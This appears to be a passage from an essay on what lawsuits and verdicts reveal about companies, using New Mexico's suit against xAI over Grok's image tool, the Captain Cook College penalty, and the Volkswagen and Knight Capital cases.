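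The dates of the warnings will matter a great deal. The state's announcement does not include them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). If testers warned managers before the image tool went on sale, the release looks reckless. If the first warnings came from users afterward, the release may have been only negligent, and the state's stronger complaint would be that the company was slow to fix the tool. The state is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation, so it has a financial reason to prove what the defendants knew.

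Proof that xAI's managers ignored what testers told them about sexual images would make it more plausible that they had paid little attention to other safeguards. But none of this would show that xAI favors a political party.

### What a verdict is for

Legislators and judges design most liability rules to compensate injured people and encourage companies to take more care, not to find out who has good values. An employer pays for its employees' wrongs partly because it profits from their work, can spread the cost and is well placed to prevent more of them. Those reasons apply whatever the employer's values are.

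In May 2025, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Captain Cook College and its parent company to pay A$30 million for the scheme. Both had entered administration that March, and the regulator could not enforce the orders against them without the court's permission. Such a penalty can still warn other colleges.

A company can likewise escape liability for reasons unrelated to its values. The claimant may have suffered no loss, or the offensive output may break no law, which is often true of political opinions. In many countries a company could deliberately instruct its chatbot to favor one party without committing an offense. Criminal prosecutors must also prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury may acquit a company that it thinks probably acted deliberately. We learn even less from settlements, such as Knight Capital's, in which the company paid a penalty without admitting or denying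 the regulator's findings.

The evidence from a trial can be more useful than the verdict. The judgments against Captain Cook College set out which safeguards it dropped, what it knew about them and why it wanted them gone. Volkswagen's plea agreement similarly recorded who had approved the cheating software, a question its American chief's testimony had left open. If New Mexico's case goes to trial, the public may learn who at xAI read the testers' warnings and when, but a settlement may keep that evidence private.
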